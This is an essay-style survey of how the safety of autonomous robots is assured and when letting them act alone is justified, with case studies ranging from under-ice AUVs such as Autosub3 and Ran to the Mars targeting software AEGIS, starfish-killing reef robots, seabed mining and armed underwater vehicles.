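*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026) draws on 11 case studies that researchers and engineers discussed at a workshop in June 2024. One concerns a drone that inspects underground mines, where it has no satellite navigation and may lose its radio signal. Its developers concentrated on one function, retracing its path and landing safely after a failure. They listed the ways this could go wrong, up to a fire or explosion, and derived safety requirements from the list. They tested the drone in a laboratory and a simulated mine, but Farrell and colleagues still want stronger evidence from the harsh conditions underground. An AUV under an ice shelf needs much the same function, and its developers have the same trouble testing it in real operating conditions.

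In the nuclear case, a small wheeled robot photographs rooms that contain radioactive material. A separate safety system runs alongside the control software and steps in if the robot breaks a safety rule. Engineers can check the logic of this safety system mathematically, so they do not have to prove everything about the more complicated software it supervises. This works well for a rule such as "keep away from the wall". It would help the survey AUV less, because its safety system would need its own classifier to recognise a buried cable, and that classifier might make the same mistakes.

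In a third case study, which is closer to the survey, a low-cost AUV follows a pipe or cable using a neural network that interprets sonar images. Its developers laid out the safety argument in GSN and verified the network and parts of the control loop, but the sea around the vehicle remained only partly known.

The University of York has published two guides to building such arguments. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a learned component, from its safety requirements and training data to testing and deployment. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole robot in its surroundings, including what it does outside its intended operating context. The table applies these and other methods to the survey AUV.

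| Method | What it requires | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | People who know the vehicle and the area | Which failures could end in a cut cable |
| Formal verification | An exact model of the software and an exact rule | That the program never orders a landing without a "clear" verdict |
| AMLAS | Safety requirements for the classifier, documented training data, separate test data | That the classifier learned from enough half-buried cables, and how often it misses one |
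| SACE | A defined operating context and a list of hazardous scenarios | That the vehicle stays safe over unfamiliar seabed |
| Monitoring during the mission | A rule that the vehicle's own sensors can check | That breaking the rule triggers a fallback |
| Statistical testing | Many independent trials in realistic conditions | An upper limit on the failure rate |

Farrell and colleagues think that combining such different kinds of evidence into one convincing argument is an unsolved problem. They also leave open how many tests are enough, although this question has a definite answer for statistical testing.

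### Counting clean missions

Suppose a vehicle has completed *n* missions without a failure, and each mission has the same unknown probability *p* of failing, whatever happened on the others. The chance of so clean a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

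The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a failure-free record this long would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 per cent therefore takes 299 clean missions, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. A single failure along the way raises the 299 to 473. Few underwater vehicles will build up such a record in the places where it matters. In an article from the National Oceanography Centre (2024), Anna Wåhlin recalls that her team had become confident after over 40 missions under ice with Ran. Forty clean missions give an upper bound of about 7 per cent on the failure rate. Ran made its dives over about five years, and at that pace 299 dives would have taken 37 years.

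The safety claim is easier to support if it is split into parts. If one landing site in 200 has a cable and the classifier misses one cable in 50, the robot will strike a cable about once in 10,000 landings. To demonstrate that rate directly, the owner would need about 30,000 landings without a strike, or 300 surveys. To show that the classifier misses fewer than one cable in 50, the trainer needs to test it on 149 known cables and have it detect them all. That would take a few weeks instead of decades, although the owner still has to support the figure of one site in 200. The tests also have to be independent and realistic, so 149 images of one cable on clean sand would not be enough.

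### When the count starts again

A clean record measures the failure rate of a particular vehicle in a particular environment. Retraining the classifier or moving the vehicle to a rockier seabed may change that rate, so the earlier missions may no longer measure it. On the strictest view, *n* then goes back to zero. That is the safe assumption after retraining a classifier, because retraining can improve it on most images but make it worse on a few that matter.

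Discarding a long record after every small change is wasteful, though. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a method for calculating how much of it an assessor can keep. In its example, a self-driving car with a clean winter record has to operate in the same city in summer. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80 per cent confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one traffic scenario in 10,000. The method uses the most pessimistic starting assumptions that fit these beliefs. After 200 clean summer scenarios, the assessor can be at least 84.4 per cent confident that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to 89.9 per cent, about the same increase as 120 more clean summer scenarios would give.

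The example keeps the car's software the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave simultaneous changes to software and environment to later work. A more basic problem for an AUV is that the calculation depends on confidence that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones, and nobody could claim that about a move from open water to the underside of a glacier.

An operator can limit the risk by widening, step by step, the conditions in which the robot may operate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme in which early deployments are restricted and confidence grows as the vehicle runs without failures. Ran's team took a similar approach. At each glacier, it started with dives near the seabed outside the ice and only gradually worked up to measurements close to the ice, according to the University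 of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*.

### What simulation can add

In a simulator, a team can run a thousand dives overnight and, without risking the vehicle, test how it responds when a rudder jams at the worst moment or an obstacle blocks its only way home. *Autonomous underwater vehicle collision avoidance for under-ice exploration* (Pebody, 2008) describes how the British AUV Autosub2, returning from a 144 km mission under Arctic ice in August 2004, met a deep ice keel that had drifted across its route.

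Simulation is good at finding faults, since one simulated collision may be enough to expose an error in the software. But even a thousand clean simulated dives don't count towards the 299 unless the simulator resembles the real sea closely enough, and it takes real dives to establish that. Farrell and colleagues call the mismatch between simulation and reality the "reality gap". In their case study of a robot arm that grasps space debris, tests on physical hardware exposed limitations in requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

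A simulator also contains only what its builders thought of. Before a 2009 expedition to Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica, the planners assumed the seabed beneath the ice was fairly flat. Their vehicle, Autosub3, found a ridge about 300 metres high, which simulated dives over a flat seabed would not have revealed.

### The loss of Autosub2

Autosub3's missions under the ice are among the best documented of any AUV's because its predecessor, Autosub2, had disappeared. *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007) reports that Autosub2 was lost on 16 February 2005 beneath 250 metres of ice, about 15 km inside the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica.

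The board of inquiry could not examine the lost Autosub2, so it estimated how likely each explanation was. *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) attributes the loss to a technical failure and judges a loss of power and an abort command to be equally likely causes. An abort is meant to save the vehicle, but Autosub3 later responded to one in open water by surfacing, which would not save a vehicle under an ice shelf. The inquiry put the probability that the fault originated in manufacture or assembly at 52 per cent, in maintenance at 25 per cent and in design at 14 per cent.

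Strutt found the team's engineering sound but saw a major management weakness in its lack of a formal procedure for assessing reliability or technical risk. In safety-case terms, the team had a good deal of evidence but no explicit argument connecting that evidence to the decision to dive.

### Asking the experts

To supply that argument, the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton, which operated the Autosubs, needed to know the probability of losing Autosub3 on a given mission. Griffiths and Trembanis called this a "trans-scientific" problem, one that people can state in scientific terms but cannot in practice solve by science alone. Other vehicles' loss records were little help. Eight of the first ten Seagliders, an early type of glider, had been lost, while the manufacturer Hydroid was believed to have lost none of about 150 vehicles.

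The team did have a detailed record of Autosub3's faults. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) lists 67 faults over 2,184 km, about one every 32 km. None had led to a loss, because the vehicle had been in open water. Eight outside experts therefore estimated the probability that each of 63 faults would cause the loss of the vehicle in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. Their average estimates differed greatly.

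| Environment | Lowest expert's average | Highest expert's average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.2% | 7.2% | 34 |
| Coastal water | 0.3% | 9.8% | 31 |
| Sea ice | 1.7% | 28% | 17 |
| Ice shelf | 7.1% | 39% | 6 |

Some experts were gloomier than others everywhere, but this explains only part of the disagreement. The expert with the highest average for the ice shelf had the second lowest for open water. Brito and Griffiths divided the experts into optimists and pessimists separately for each environment, and averaged the answers within each group. Under the ice shelf there were two optimists and six pessimists. The labels were only approximate, since the optimists gave a higher chance of loss than the pessimists (98 per cent against 83 per cent) if a loose line jammed the propulsion motor.

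To turn these judgments into a risk for a whole mission, Brito and Griffiths adapted the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to work out how long patients survive. The ordinary version counts deaths. With no losses to count, they treated each fault as a fraction of a loss:

$$\hat S(r) = \prod_{r_i < r}\left(1 - \frac{P(e_i)}{n_i}\right)$$

Here *S* is the probability that the vehicle survives to a distance *r*, *P(eᵢ)* is the experts' probability that the fault at distance *rᵢ* would have destroyed it, and *nᵢ* is the number of records that extend at least that far. If 20 records reach 30 km and a fault there has a 40 per cent chance of causing a loss, the estimated probability of survival falls by 2 per cent at that point.

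### Under Pine Island Glacier

The centre's director decided how much risk of losing Autosub3 was acceptable for the 2009 expedition, from 10 per cent for the smallest set of missions to 23 per cent for the largest. The risk estimated with the model was 26 to 56 per cent for the smallest set and 64 to 96 per cent for the largest. The optimists' figures were at the lower end of each range, and even these exceeded the acceptable risk for every plan.

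Two changes brought the estimates down. First, the engineers redesigned an actuator that had failed and removed that mission's faults from the data. This was generous, because they kept the rest of the record, whereas a strict count would restart after a redesign. Removing the faults is reasonable if the repair works and causes no new problems, but Brito and Dawson (2020) later pointed out that nobody had examined how reliably experts judge whether a repair will work.

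The second change was to keep the vehicle under observation at the start of each mission. In the optimists' model, the chance of survival dropped by about 10 percentage points over the first 30 km and by only about 2 over the next 70, so a vehicle that was going to fail would often do so early. If it ran under observation for 28 to 48 km, depending on the plan, before it went under the ice, the risk fell within the director's limits.

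Autosub3 completed three missions, each 30 km under the glacier and back. On the fourth, 55 km in, its collision avoidance failed and it struck the ice. It returned to open water on its own with a damaged nose. It had also found the ridge, which the scientists wanted two more missions to study.

Three of the centre's own experts reassessed the risk. They gave a collision like this a 58 per cent chance of causing a loss, and Brito and Griffiths fitted a smooth survival curve, a Weibull distribution, to the updated data:

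$$S(r) = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{r}{3055}\right)^{0.5716}\right]$$

with *r* in kilometres. From this they estimated a risk of about 5 per cent for each mission and 9 per cent for the two together, assuming 100 km under the ice and 48 km of monitoring. Their curve gives those results only if the monitored 48 km count as part of the 100. If the vehicle travels 48 km under observation and then 100 km under the ice, the same formula gives 8 per cent for each mission and 15 per cent for both. The calculation therefore seems to have understated the risk, though perhaps not by enough to change the decision, since the director had been willing to accept 20 per cent for a fuller programme. The director approved the two missions, and the vehicle returned from both.

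Autosub3 covered 510 km under the glacier on six missions and returned from all of them. That is an excellent result for an expedition but weak support for the model, because it rules out only loss rates above 39 per cent. The fault record is a little more informative. The vehicle travelled about 540 km from the first test dive to the collision, and at the earlier rate the team would have expected about 17 faults over that distance. Brito and Griffiths count two. Some of the improvement is probably real, since many of the earlier missions were trials meant to bring out faults. But Brito and Griffiths also mention minor failures on the test dive that are not in their count, so the standard for what counted as a fault may have changed too.

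The director's limits depended on the cost of the vehicle, its operation and its replacement. Those costs are a suitable basis for a dive that mainly risks the owner's vehicle, but they would not settle how often a survey may cut somebody else's cable, which is partly a moral question.

A later accident shows why the experts had to judge each fault separately for each environment. A faulty navigation sensor sent Autosub3 the wrong way in the Celtic Sea, and it hit the seabed and became tangled in a discarded fishing net. According to the National Oceanography Centre's *Loss and return of Autosub 3*, searchers located it from its emergency beacon, another ship collected it a few weeks later, and engineers repaired it within two months. If the same fault had occurred under an ice shelf, the vehicle would probably have been lost permanently.

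### The loss of Ran

Ran had a longer record under the ice than Autosub3 had at Pine Island. In January 2024 it made several successful dives in Antarctica, but it did not appear at its meeting point after the last dive planned for the expedition. The ship turned back from its journey home, and the team searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones. The vehicle is very likely still deep under the Dotson Ice Shelf, according to the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, and nobody knows what went wrong.

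If Ran made exactly 40 safe missions before the one on which it was lost, the upper bound on its loss rate rises from 7 to about 11 per cent per mission. The more natural estimate, one loss in 41, is between 2 and 3 per cent. At a risk of 2.5 per cent per dive, a vehicle has a 36 per cent chance of surviving 40 dives. The accident therefore does not show that the team misjudged the odds. Wåhlin said afterwards that they had known such a loss could happen and had even thought it a likely end for the vehicle, which had cost 38 million Swedish kronor.

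The wreck is out of reach, so the designers of its successor, Ran II, cannot correct the fault that caused the loss. They can only make a range of failures less likely. Ran II will have improved navigation, according to the University of Gothenburg, as well as the stronger decision support for emergencies. These changes should make it safer, but on a strict count they also reset its number of failure-free missions to zero.

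## When letting the machine decide alone is justified

Ran's team could accept losing its vehicle on one dive in 40. A cable company would not accept a survey that cut a cable on one dive in 40. Whether a failure rate is good enough depends on what a failure would cost, who would pay for it and what else the owner could have done. Before an owner lets a robot decide alone, six questions are worth asking:

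1. Is supervision impossible, or does it cost more than it saves?
2. Is the worst credible harm limited, and preferably reversible?
3. Have the people exposed to the risk accepted it, or will someone compensate them?
4. Will the surroundings stay within what the robot's makers tested?
5. Can the robot refrain from acting when it is unsure?
6. Does a named person or company answer for the result?

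### What each condition is for

Losing contact does not by itself justify autonomy, because many decisions can wait until the vehicle surfaces. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science in Space*, compare how long a decision can wait with how long help takes to arrive. They would let a machine act on opportunities that are about to expire, but keep ways for it to pause or consult people. The case for autonomy also depends on what supervision would involve, since a ship standing by for ten days is expensive and its crew run the ordinary risks of working at sea.

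The limit on harm has to cover the whole mission, since an unsupervised robot can repeat a mistake until somebody comes back. Physical limits are the most dependable. A robot that carries 20 doses of poison cannot poison more than 20 animals, whatever its software does. Reversible harm is preferable because the owner can repair it after reading the logs.

Acceptance and compensation protect people who gain nothing from the mission. A cable company can recover the cost of a repair, and a ship's crew can agree to a risk in return for wages. Neither works for someone who dies, or for wildlife. For wildlife, the nearest substitute is permission from a public authority that must consider more than the interests of the robot's owner.

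Testing covers only the conditions people thought to test, and *Assured Autonomy* warns that open environments can change abruptly and may contain adversaries. A robot can also go wrong in calm, familiar surroundings if its makers left something out. Wang and colleagues describe Zoë, a rover that interpreted minerals during field trials on Earth by choosing from a list of explanations. The list omitted one way the clay mineral kaolinite forms in soil, so in the first season Zoë wrongly attributed the clay to hot water, and the team had to revise the list.

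A robot that can refrain gives some protection against such gaps, provided that it recognises its own doubt and that doing nothing is safe.

*The use of emerging autonomous technologies for ocean monitoring* (2025), which draws on interviews with 46 experts, describes uncertainty about the last condition. If an AI-operated platform malfunctions, it may be unclear whether the manufacturer, the operator or the AI system is responsible. The manufacturer and operator can agree by contract before launch how to divide responsibility between them. Holding the AI system responsible would leave the victim with no one to seek redress from.

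### Which conditions can give way

Every mission needs a named party. Naming one takes one line in the mission order, and no owner has a good reason to leave it out. Every mission also needs a limit on the harm, because without one nobody can price insurance or compare the mission with its alternatives. Acceptance or compensation is necessary when the mission could seriously hurt anyone outside the project.

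Owners can trade the other conditions against one another. A robot that reliably stops when its uncertainty is high can enter less familiar water than one that cannot stop safely. An owner can relax the requirements for both familiar water and safe stopping if a failure would do very little harm, or would harm only the owner. Whether the harm can be reversed also matters less when it is small, such as a scratch on a rock.

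If a person can easily check each of the robot's actions, even a small reduction in harm justifies the check. But when checking means sending a crew into danger, the owner has to weigh the risk to the crew against the harm the check might prevent.

### Comparing the expected harms

Suppose an AUV has to work in rough water, where supervising it means keeping a crewed ship close by. In this example, whose figures are all invented, the unsupervised vehicle has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing an accident that harms outsiders. Supervision cuts this to 0.1 per cent but gives the crew a 0.05 per cent chance of a serious accident. On a common scale of harm, the owner rates the crew accident at 3,000 and the accident to outsiders at 200.

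| Harm to outsiders | Alone | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5% × 200 = 1.0 | 0.1% × 200 + 0.05% × 3,000 = 1.7 |
| 2,000 | 0.5% × 2,000 = 10 | 0.1% × 2,000 + 0.05% × 3,000 = 3.5 |

With the smaller harm, sending the vehicle alone is better. With the larger one, it is much worse. In general, if *H* is the harm to outsiders, *C* the harm to the crew, *q* the chance of a crew accident, and *p* the chance of harming outsiders alone or supervised, autonomy does better when

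$$H < \frac{q\,C}{p_{\text{alone}} - p_{\text{supervised}}}$$

Here the limit is 1.5 / 0.004 = 375. With the same software and failure rate, letting the vehicle work alone is therefore justified near something worth 200 but not near something worth 400.

The sum counts harm the same whoever suffers it. In the first row, sending the vehicle alone spares the crew an expected harm of 1.5 but raises the expected harm to outsiders from 0.2 to 1.0. The crew chose the work and are paid for it, while the outsiders may not know the vehicle exists. If the worst outcome is a cut cable, the owner can insure against it and pay for the repair, so the lower total is a good reason to go without the ship. But if the worst outcome is an injured diver, the owner would be protecting its own staff by putting a stranger at more risk, and the lower total doesn't make that fair.

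The probabilities are also much less certain than they look. If the other figures are right, autonomy comes out ahead in the first comparison only if the vehicle's failure rate is below 0.85 per cent. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence would take 351 missions without a failure. Ran's 40 failure-free missions gave an upper bound of about 7 per cent, and at that rate the expected harm would be 14 instead of 1. An owner who risks only its own vehicle can reasonably use its best estimate, but a figure nearer the upper bound is fairer when an error would harm strangers.

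Finally, the table compares only two options, and there are others. An uncrewed boat could follow the AUV and relay its messages, which would give most of the benefit of supervision without putting a crew at risk. If it worked as well as the ship, the expected harm in the first row would fall to 0.2, and there would be no case for autonomy. The owner could also cancel the mission, which would reduce the expected harm to zero. An expected harm of 1.0 is justified only if the mission is worth more than that, and not only to the company that profits from it.

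### Surveying under the ice

An under-ice survey is probably the easiest of these missions to justify, even though it is the most likely to lose the vehicle. It meets the first condition because supervision is impossible. It fails two others because the surroundings go beyond what anyone has tested and the vehicle cannot stop safely. But nearly all the harm would fall on the owner, who has accepted that risk, and a ship cannot take the measurements.

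Losing the vehicle would harm outsiders only slightly, by leaving behind a wreck with batteries that nobody can remove. Letting it decide alone would not be justified if it were entering a sealed lake beneath a glacier, where it could contaminate a long-isolated ecosystem. The owner can accept the loss of a vehicle, but has no right to accept that contamination on everyone else's behalf.

### A rover that chooses its own rocks

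AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) is NASA software that lets a Mars rover choose which rocks to measure. The rover's instrument fires a laser that turns a spot of rock, usually less than a millimetre wide, into plasma, and a spectrometer identifies the elements from its light. *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) explains how the software chooses a target. The rover photographs its surroundings, and the software looks for sharp edges that join into closed outlines. It measures the size, brightness, shape and distance of each outlined object, discards the unsuitable ones, ranks the rest against a profile that scientists have set, and points the instrument at the top-ranked one.

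Scientists could choose which rocks a Mars rover measures after a drive, but they have no pictures of the new location until shortly before they plan the next day. Without the targeting software AEGIS, they would have to leave the hours in between unused for such measurements or aim blind. According to NASA JPL, in its first year on Curiosity AEGIS hit the preferred type of material more than 93 per cent of the time, against about 24 per cent expected from blind aiming. By 11 May 2026 it had selected 596 targets for Curiosity and 293 for Perseverance.

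Wang and colleagues point out that agreement with the scientists' preferences differs from the quality of the discoveries. Perseverance's usual profile favours pale bedrock, so it will tend to pass over a dark loose stone that might have been more interesting. That bias can matter when the software makes many of the choices. Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument on the Mars 2020 Perseverance*, count 112 laser targets over one 83-day stretch of driving, 56 chosen by people and 56 by AEGIS. For most of AEGIS's 56, however, the alternative was no targeted measurement at all, and some of its choices have been valuable, including the rock that gave Curiosity its highest chlorine reading.

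The serious danger is that the rover could damage itself with the laser or ruin the instrument by pointing its telescope too near the sun. AEGIS rules out targets in the direction of the rover or the sun, and the rover's own software separately blocks unsafe commands. AEGIS also cancels a target if the wheels or arm have moved since it chose the target, because the safety check may no longer be valid. A survey AUV could likewise discard its finding that a landing site is clear if it drifts before landing.

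AEGIS can also skip a measurement. Once, when Perseverance had stopped on a slope with the sun in the picture, the software found few rocks, rejected them all because it could not judge their distance reliably, and took no measurement. The team pointed the camera away from the west for the rest of that campaign. NASA had also extended the software's authority in stages. On Curiosity, engineers first let it process images and select targets, and only later let it fire the laser.

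*Space AI* (2025) calls this pattern "conservative autonomy", meaning that the software acts within limits people authorised beforehand. AEGIS comfortably meets all six conditions. Its record supports delegation where a mistake wastes an hour and leaves a tiny pit in a rock, but it is much weaker evidence for delegation where other people would bear the consequences.

NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the team used a vision-capable AI to plan a route without human route planners. Signal delay does not justify delegating that job, because people can plan a route before they send it. The justification has to be saved labour or better routes.

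### Robots that kill starfish

COTSbot's operators can nearly always supervise it, but it kills animals. Its early detector looked for spiky textures and was about 65 per cent accurate, according to ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*. Some corals are spiky too, so the engineers switched to detecting starfish by shape, structure and colour. QUT, which built the robot, now reports 99.4 per cent accuracy in *Eliminating invasive reef species*.

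The engineers were cautious about letting the robot act alone. Before the first reef trial, QUT (2015) announced that a person would verify every identification before the robot could inject. Vision Systems Design's *Autonomous underwater vehicle designed to destroy harmful starfish successfully deployed* (2016) reports that COTSbot spent much of the trials tethered to a boat with a wireless link, while the team looked through its cameras and approved injections. They let it work by itself only once they were satisfied, and they kept monitoring it. Its successor, RangerBot, can also inject starfish, but it has gentler jobs too, such as monitoring bleached coral and delivering coral larvae to damaged reefs.

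Neither robot has replaced the divers. Xinhua's *Scientists attract wild starfish using natural lure on Great Barrier Reef* (2026) reported on 2 December that control still relies on trained people who find and inject each starfish. The Reef Authority, which manages the marine park, says divers killed 64,879 starfish in 17,528 hours underwater in the year to June 2026.

An accuracy of 99.4 per cent does not by itself show that the robot can be left to inject alone, because the share of injections that go wrong also depends on how common the starfish are. Suppose the robot examines 1,000 objects and is right about 99.4 per cent of the starfish and 99.4 per cent of everything else. If 500 of the objects are starfish, it injects about 497 of them and about 3 other objects. If only 10 are starfish, it probably injects all 10 and about 6 other objects, so more than a third of its injections are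 mistakes.

The robot would therefore be least reliable where starfish are scarce, which is also where killing them does the least good. The species is native to the reef, and UA.News' *Starfish may support coral diversity* describes University of Sydney research suggesting that small numbers may help slow-growing corals by eating their faster-growing competitors. The control programme aims for sustainable numbers rather than eradication, so a robot must be programmed to stop once the starfish are sparse enough.

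Human approval takes little work in those conditions. The divers' figures come to 3.7 starfish per diver-hour. If robots found them at the same rate, one person supervising ten robots would have 37 pictures an hour to check. At the density the Reef Authority describes as well above sustainable, at least 12 starfish per diver-hour, the same person would have at least 120 pictures an hour to check and might start approving them without looking.

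Operators would therefore be justified in letting the robot inject alone during a dense outbreak, with a fixed number of doses and an instruction to stop when starfish become scarce. On a reef with few starfish, the robot should still ask a person before injecting. QUT says the bile salts leave no residual effects on the environment, which limits the damage from a mistaken injection, although the injected animal may still die. Xinhua reports that a fifth recorded outbreak is emerging in the north of the reef, so operators may soon face dense conditions.

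Missed starfish are a smaller worry, because a robot can search the same coral again and divers miss starfish too. *A quantitative comparison of tools for monitoring the abundance of crown-of-thorns starfish* (Lawrence, Foster and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which divers missed at least 20 per cent of starfish even in very intensive searches.

A newer system can use a less accurate detector because staff can check what it finds. *The COTS Surveillance System (CSS)* (Bainbridge, Armin and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera sled that a boat tows over the reef. Its software detects starfish with 87 per cent accuracy and feeding scars with only 40 per cent, and it shows the results to staff on board. They can call in the divers or snorkel down to check for themselves, so a false alarm means a short swim.

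### Turning a valve

Suppose an oil company keeps an AUV at a docking station on the seabed, where it inspects a wellhead and can turn valves on a control panel. A person can reset a valve in minutes but can't undo an oil spill. The worst possible harm is therefore large, which favours supervision in the earlier comparison.

Supervision is also easy to provide. A docking station can have a cable to a platform or to land, and a vehicle within a few tens of metres of the station can communicate with it by light signals or a short tether. Unless oil is already escaping, the vehicle can wait for an engineer's answer. The company would save very little by letting the vehicle decide alone, so routine valve work fails the first condition.

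A leak while the link is down is a harder case, because doing nothing is no longer safe. The company can authorise the vehicle in advance to close one named valve if two independent pressure sensors indicate a leak and the vehicle has had no contact for a set time. The vehicle may never open a valve. Closing a valve can also do harm, by causing a pressure surge or cutting off a customer, so engineers need to work through the consequences for that valve beforehand. If they cannot decide how the vehicle should respond to a leak, there is no basis for letting it act alone.

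### Mining the seabed

Mining companies want to collect nodules, potato-sized lumps of metal ore, from plains on the seabed several kilometres down. The large collectors tested so far receive power and commands through a cable from a ship, so a pilot can stop them. Some developers propose untethered vehicles that would pick up nodules one at a time and leave those with visible animals on them.

Better recognition would spare some animals, but most of the harm comes from collecting the nodules as planned. Nodules grow only millimetres in a million years, and for some deep-sea animals they are the only hard surface for a long way. A vehicle that works perfectly still removes that surface permanently. An estimate of expected harm that counts only malfunctions would miss nearly all the harm that matters here, and a low failure rate would do little to reduce it.

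The decision that needs justifying is whether to mine at all. Some of the people it affects are not yet born, so they cannot accept the risk, and nobody knows how to compensate them. A public authority has to decide on their behalf, and may refuse. If it allows mining, the choice between a cabled and an untethered vehicle can be tested against the six conditions like any other. An untethered vehicle should have to leave a nodule alone when its cameras cannot show whether anything lives on it, even if the vehicle comes back half empty.

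### Decisions that no machine should make

By the standard described so far, a machine may decide alone if it performs well enough under the right conditions. Albrecht and colleagues reject this standard where responsibility is paramount, as they think it is when a weapon kills people. In such cases, they hold that full autonomy is unjustified however safe the machine is.

The argument also applies to decisions that kill nobody. A program might weigh mining metals against protecting deep-sea habitats and give better answers than any committee, judged by what thoughtful people conclude after years of study. The people affected could still object to letting it decide, because they have a claim to a decision-maker they can question, try to persuade and remove from office. Better answers do not give the program the authority to decide, just as a stranger who would choose a better school for someone's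 child has no right to enrol the child there.

Someone who imposes a serious loss on others ought to understand that loss. A program can put a number on a destroyed habitat without understanding the loss, so the people who bear it never get the consideration they are owed. Making a manager answerable for whatever the program decides does not fix this, because the manager is accepting blame for a judgment they did not make.

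Defenders of delegation can answer that keeping a person in charge can also harm people. If a machine would cause half as many oil spills as a human operator, the people harmed by the extra spills can ask why they should suffer so that someone else could exercise judgment. People can also exercise authority by setting a rule that a machine applies. A city that sets a speed limit decides what counts as speeding, and the camera that enforces the limit only measures speed. Similarly, scientists decide which rocks they want, and AEGIS looks for them.

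This reply works when people have already made the value judgement and left the machine a question of fact. "Is there a cable here?" is a question of fact, although a person still has to decide how many missed cables are acceptable. The instruction "Avoid areas of ecological importance" leaves the machine to judge what is important. A regulator can turn much of that instruction into factual questions by marking closed areas on a chart and setting the number of sponges per square metre at which the vehicle must turn back.

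Some choices cannot be rewritten this way. Suppose that, in a situation nobody had foreseen, the AUV at the wellhead could stop a leak only by shutting off the fuel that powers an occupied platform, endangering the people on it. Here the critics seem right, and better software would not resolve their objection. If engineers can see that a vehicle might face this kind of conflict, they should keep it on a cable, even if they cannot say exactly what the conflict would be.

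## Armed underwater vehicles and the choice of targets

The wellhead AUV would endanger people only in an emergency nobody had planned for. An armed vehicle is built to sink ships with people on board, so its commander has to decide before launch how much of the targeting to leave to software. Navies have some experience of this, because mines and torpedoes have long struck ships when nobody could stop them.

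### Mines, torpedoes and the 1907 rules

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, navies used contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, widely and without restriction. Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, trace Hague Convention VIII of 1907 to the danger this posed to merchant shipping. In the text that the U.S. State Department publishes, Article 1 forbids:

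- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them;
- anchored contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose;
- torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their mark.

Navies must also warn shipowners about minefields they no longer watch, as soon as military needs allow, and do their utmost to remove their mines after the war. The convention applies only if every country in the war has joined it. Steven Haines finds in *1907 Hague Convention VIII* that it has never strictly applied in any war since, but has influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their settled practice.

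The 1907 rules allow the weapon to be left unsupervised but limit how long and where it stays dangerous. Later weapons automate more decisions. The American CAPTOR, in use since 1979, holds a torpedo in a container moored to the seabed. It listens for the sound of an enemy submarine and launches the torpedo without human approval. CAPTOR seems to meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

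Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for an autonomous weapon's crimes, wrote *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (2016) with George Lucas, who worked on the Naval Postgraduate School's mission orders. They note that CAPTOR caused no great international outcry, but warn against reading much into this. CAPTOR stays in one place, poses little danger to surface crews because it targets only submarines, and had not killed any civilians by 2016.

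A torpedo that runs at 40 knots for 15 minutes can reach ships up to 10 nautical miles away, and the officer who fires it has a fair idea which ships those are. A vehicle that searches for targets at 3 knots for three weeks can cover about 1,500 nautical miles, and nobody knows at launch which ships it will meet. It is also unclear when the old rule would require such a vehicle to be disarmed. Nasu and Letts ask at what point a self-guided vehicle has "missed", since it can turn round and search again. An expiry time is the obvious substitute. Sparrow and Lucas think such weapons must reliably make themselves harmless on instruction or after a set period. Only the set period works for a vehicle that cannot receive instructions.

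### Telling one ship from another

The principle of distinction requires armed forces to attack only military targets and take care to spare civilians. Sparrow and Lucas think that if robots can learn to do this anywhere, it will be at sea. There are far fewer vessels on an ocean than people in a city, and radar and sonar separate warships from civilian ships better than sensors separate fighters from civilians on land. Military submarines seem easiest to identify, because few civilian submarines are as large or sound like them, and those few mostly work around oil rigs and cables.

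The vehicle would also have to tell whether a warship belongs to an enemy or a neutral country. Some navies' ships have a distinctive sound or radar profile. For the rest, the vehicle would have to infer nationality from where the ship has been and how it is behaving. Designers could avoid the problem by letting the vehicle attack only ships that are firing, though Sparrow and Lucas note that this would make the vehicle much less useful for closing an area to an enemy.

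An enemy ship that has clearly surrendered is no longer a lawful target. Crews signal surrender with flags, lights and changes in how the ship moves, and a submerged vehicle that relies on sonar cannot see a flag. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that warships might one day carry a surrender beacon. An acoustic beacon could reach underwater vehicles, but a crew could also switch it on to escape an attack and then resume fighting.

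A badly damaged ship may be unable to signal. People can sometimes tell that a listing ship can no longer fight, and Sparrow and Lucas would require a machine to be at least as good at this. A vehicle that relies only on passive sonar may have difficulty distinguishing a crippled ship with silent engines from one lying in wait.

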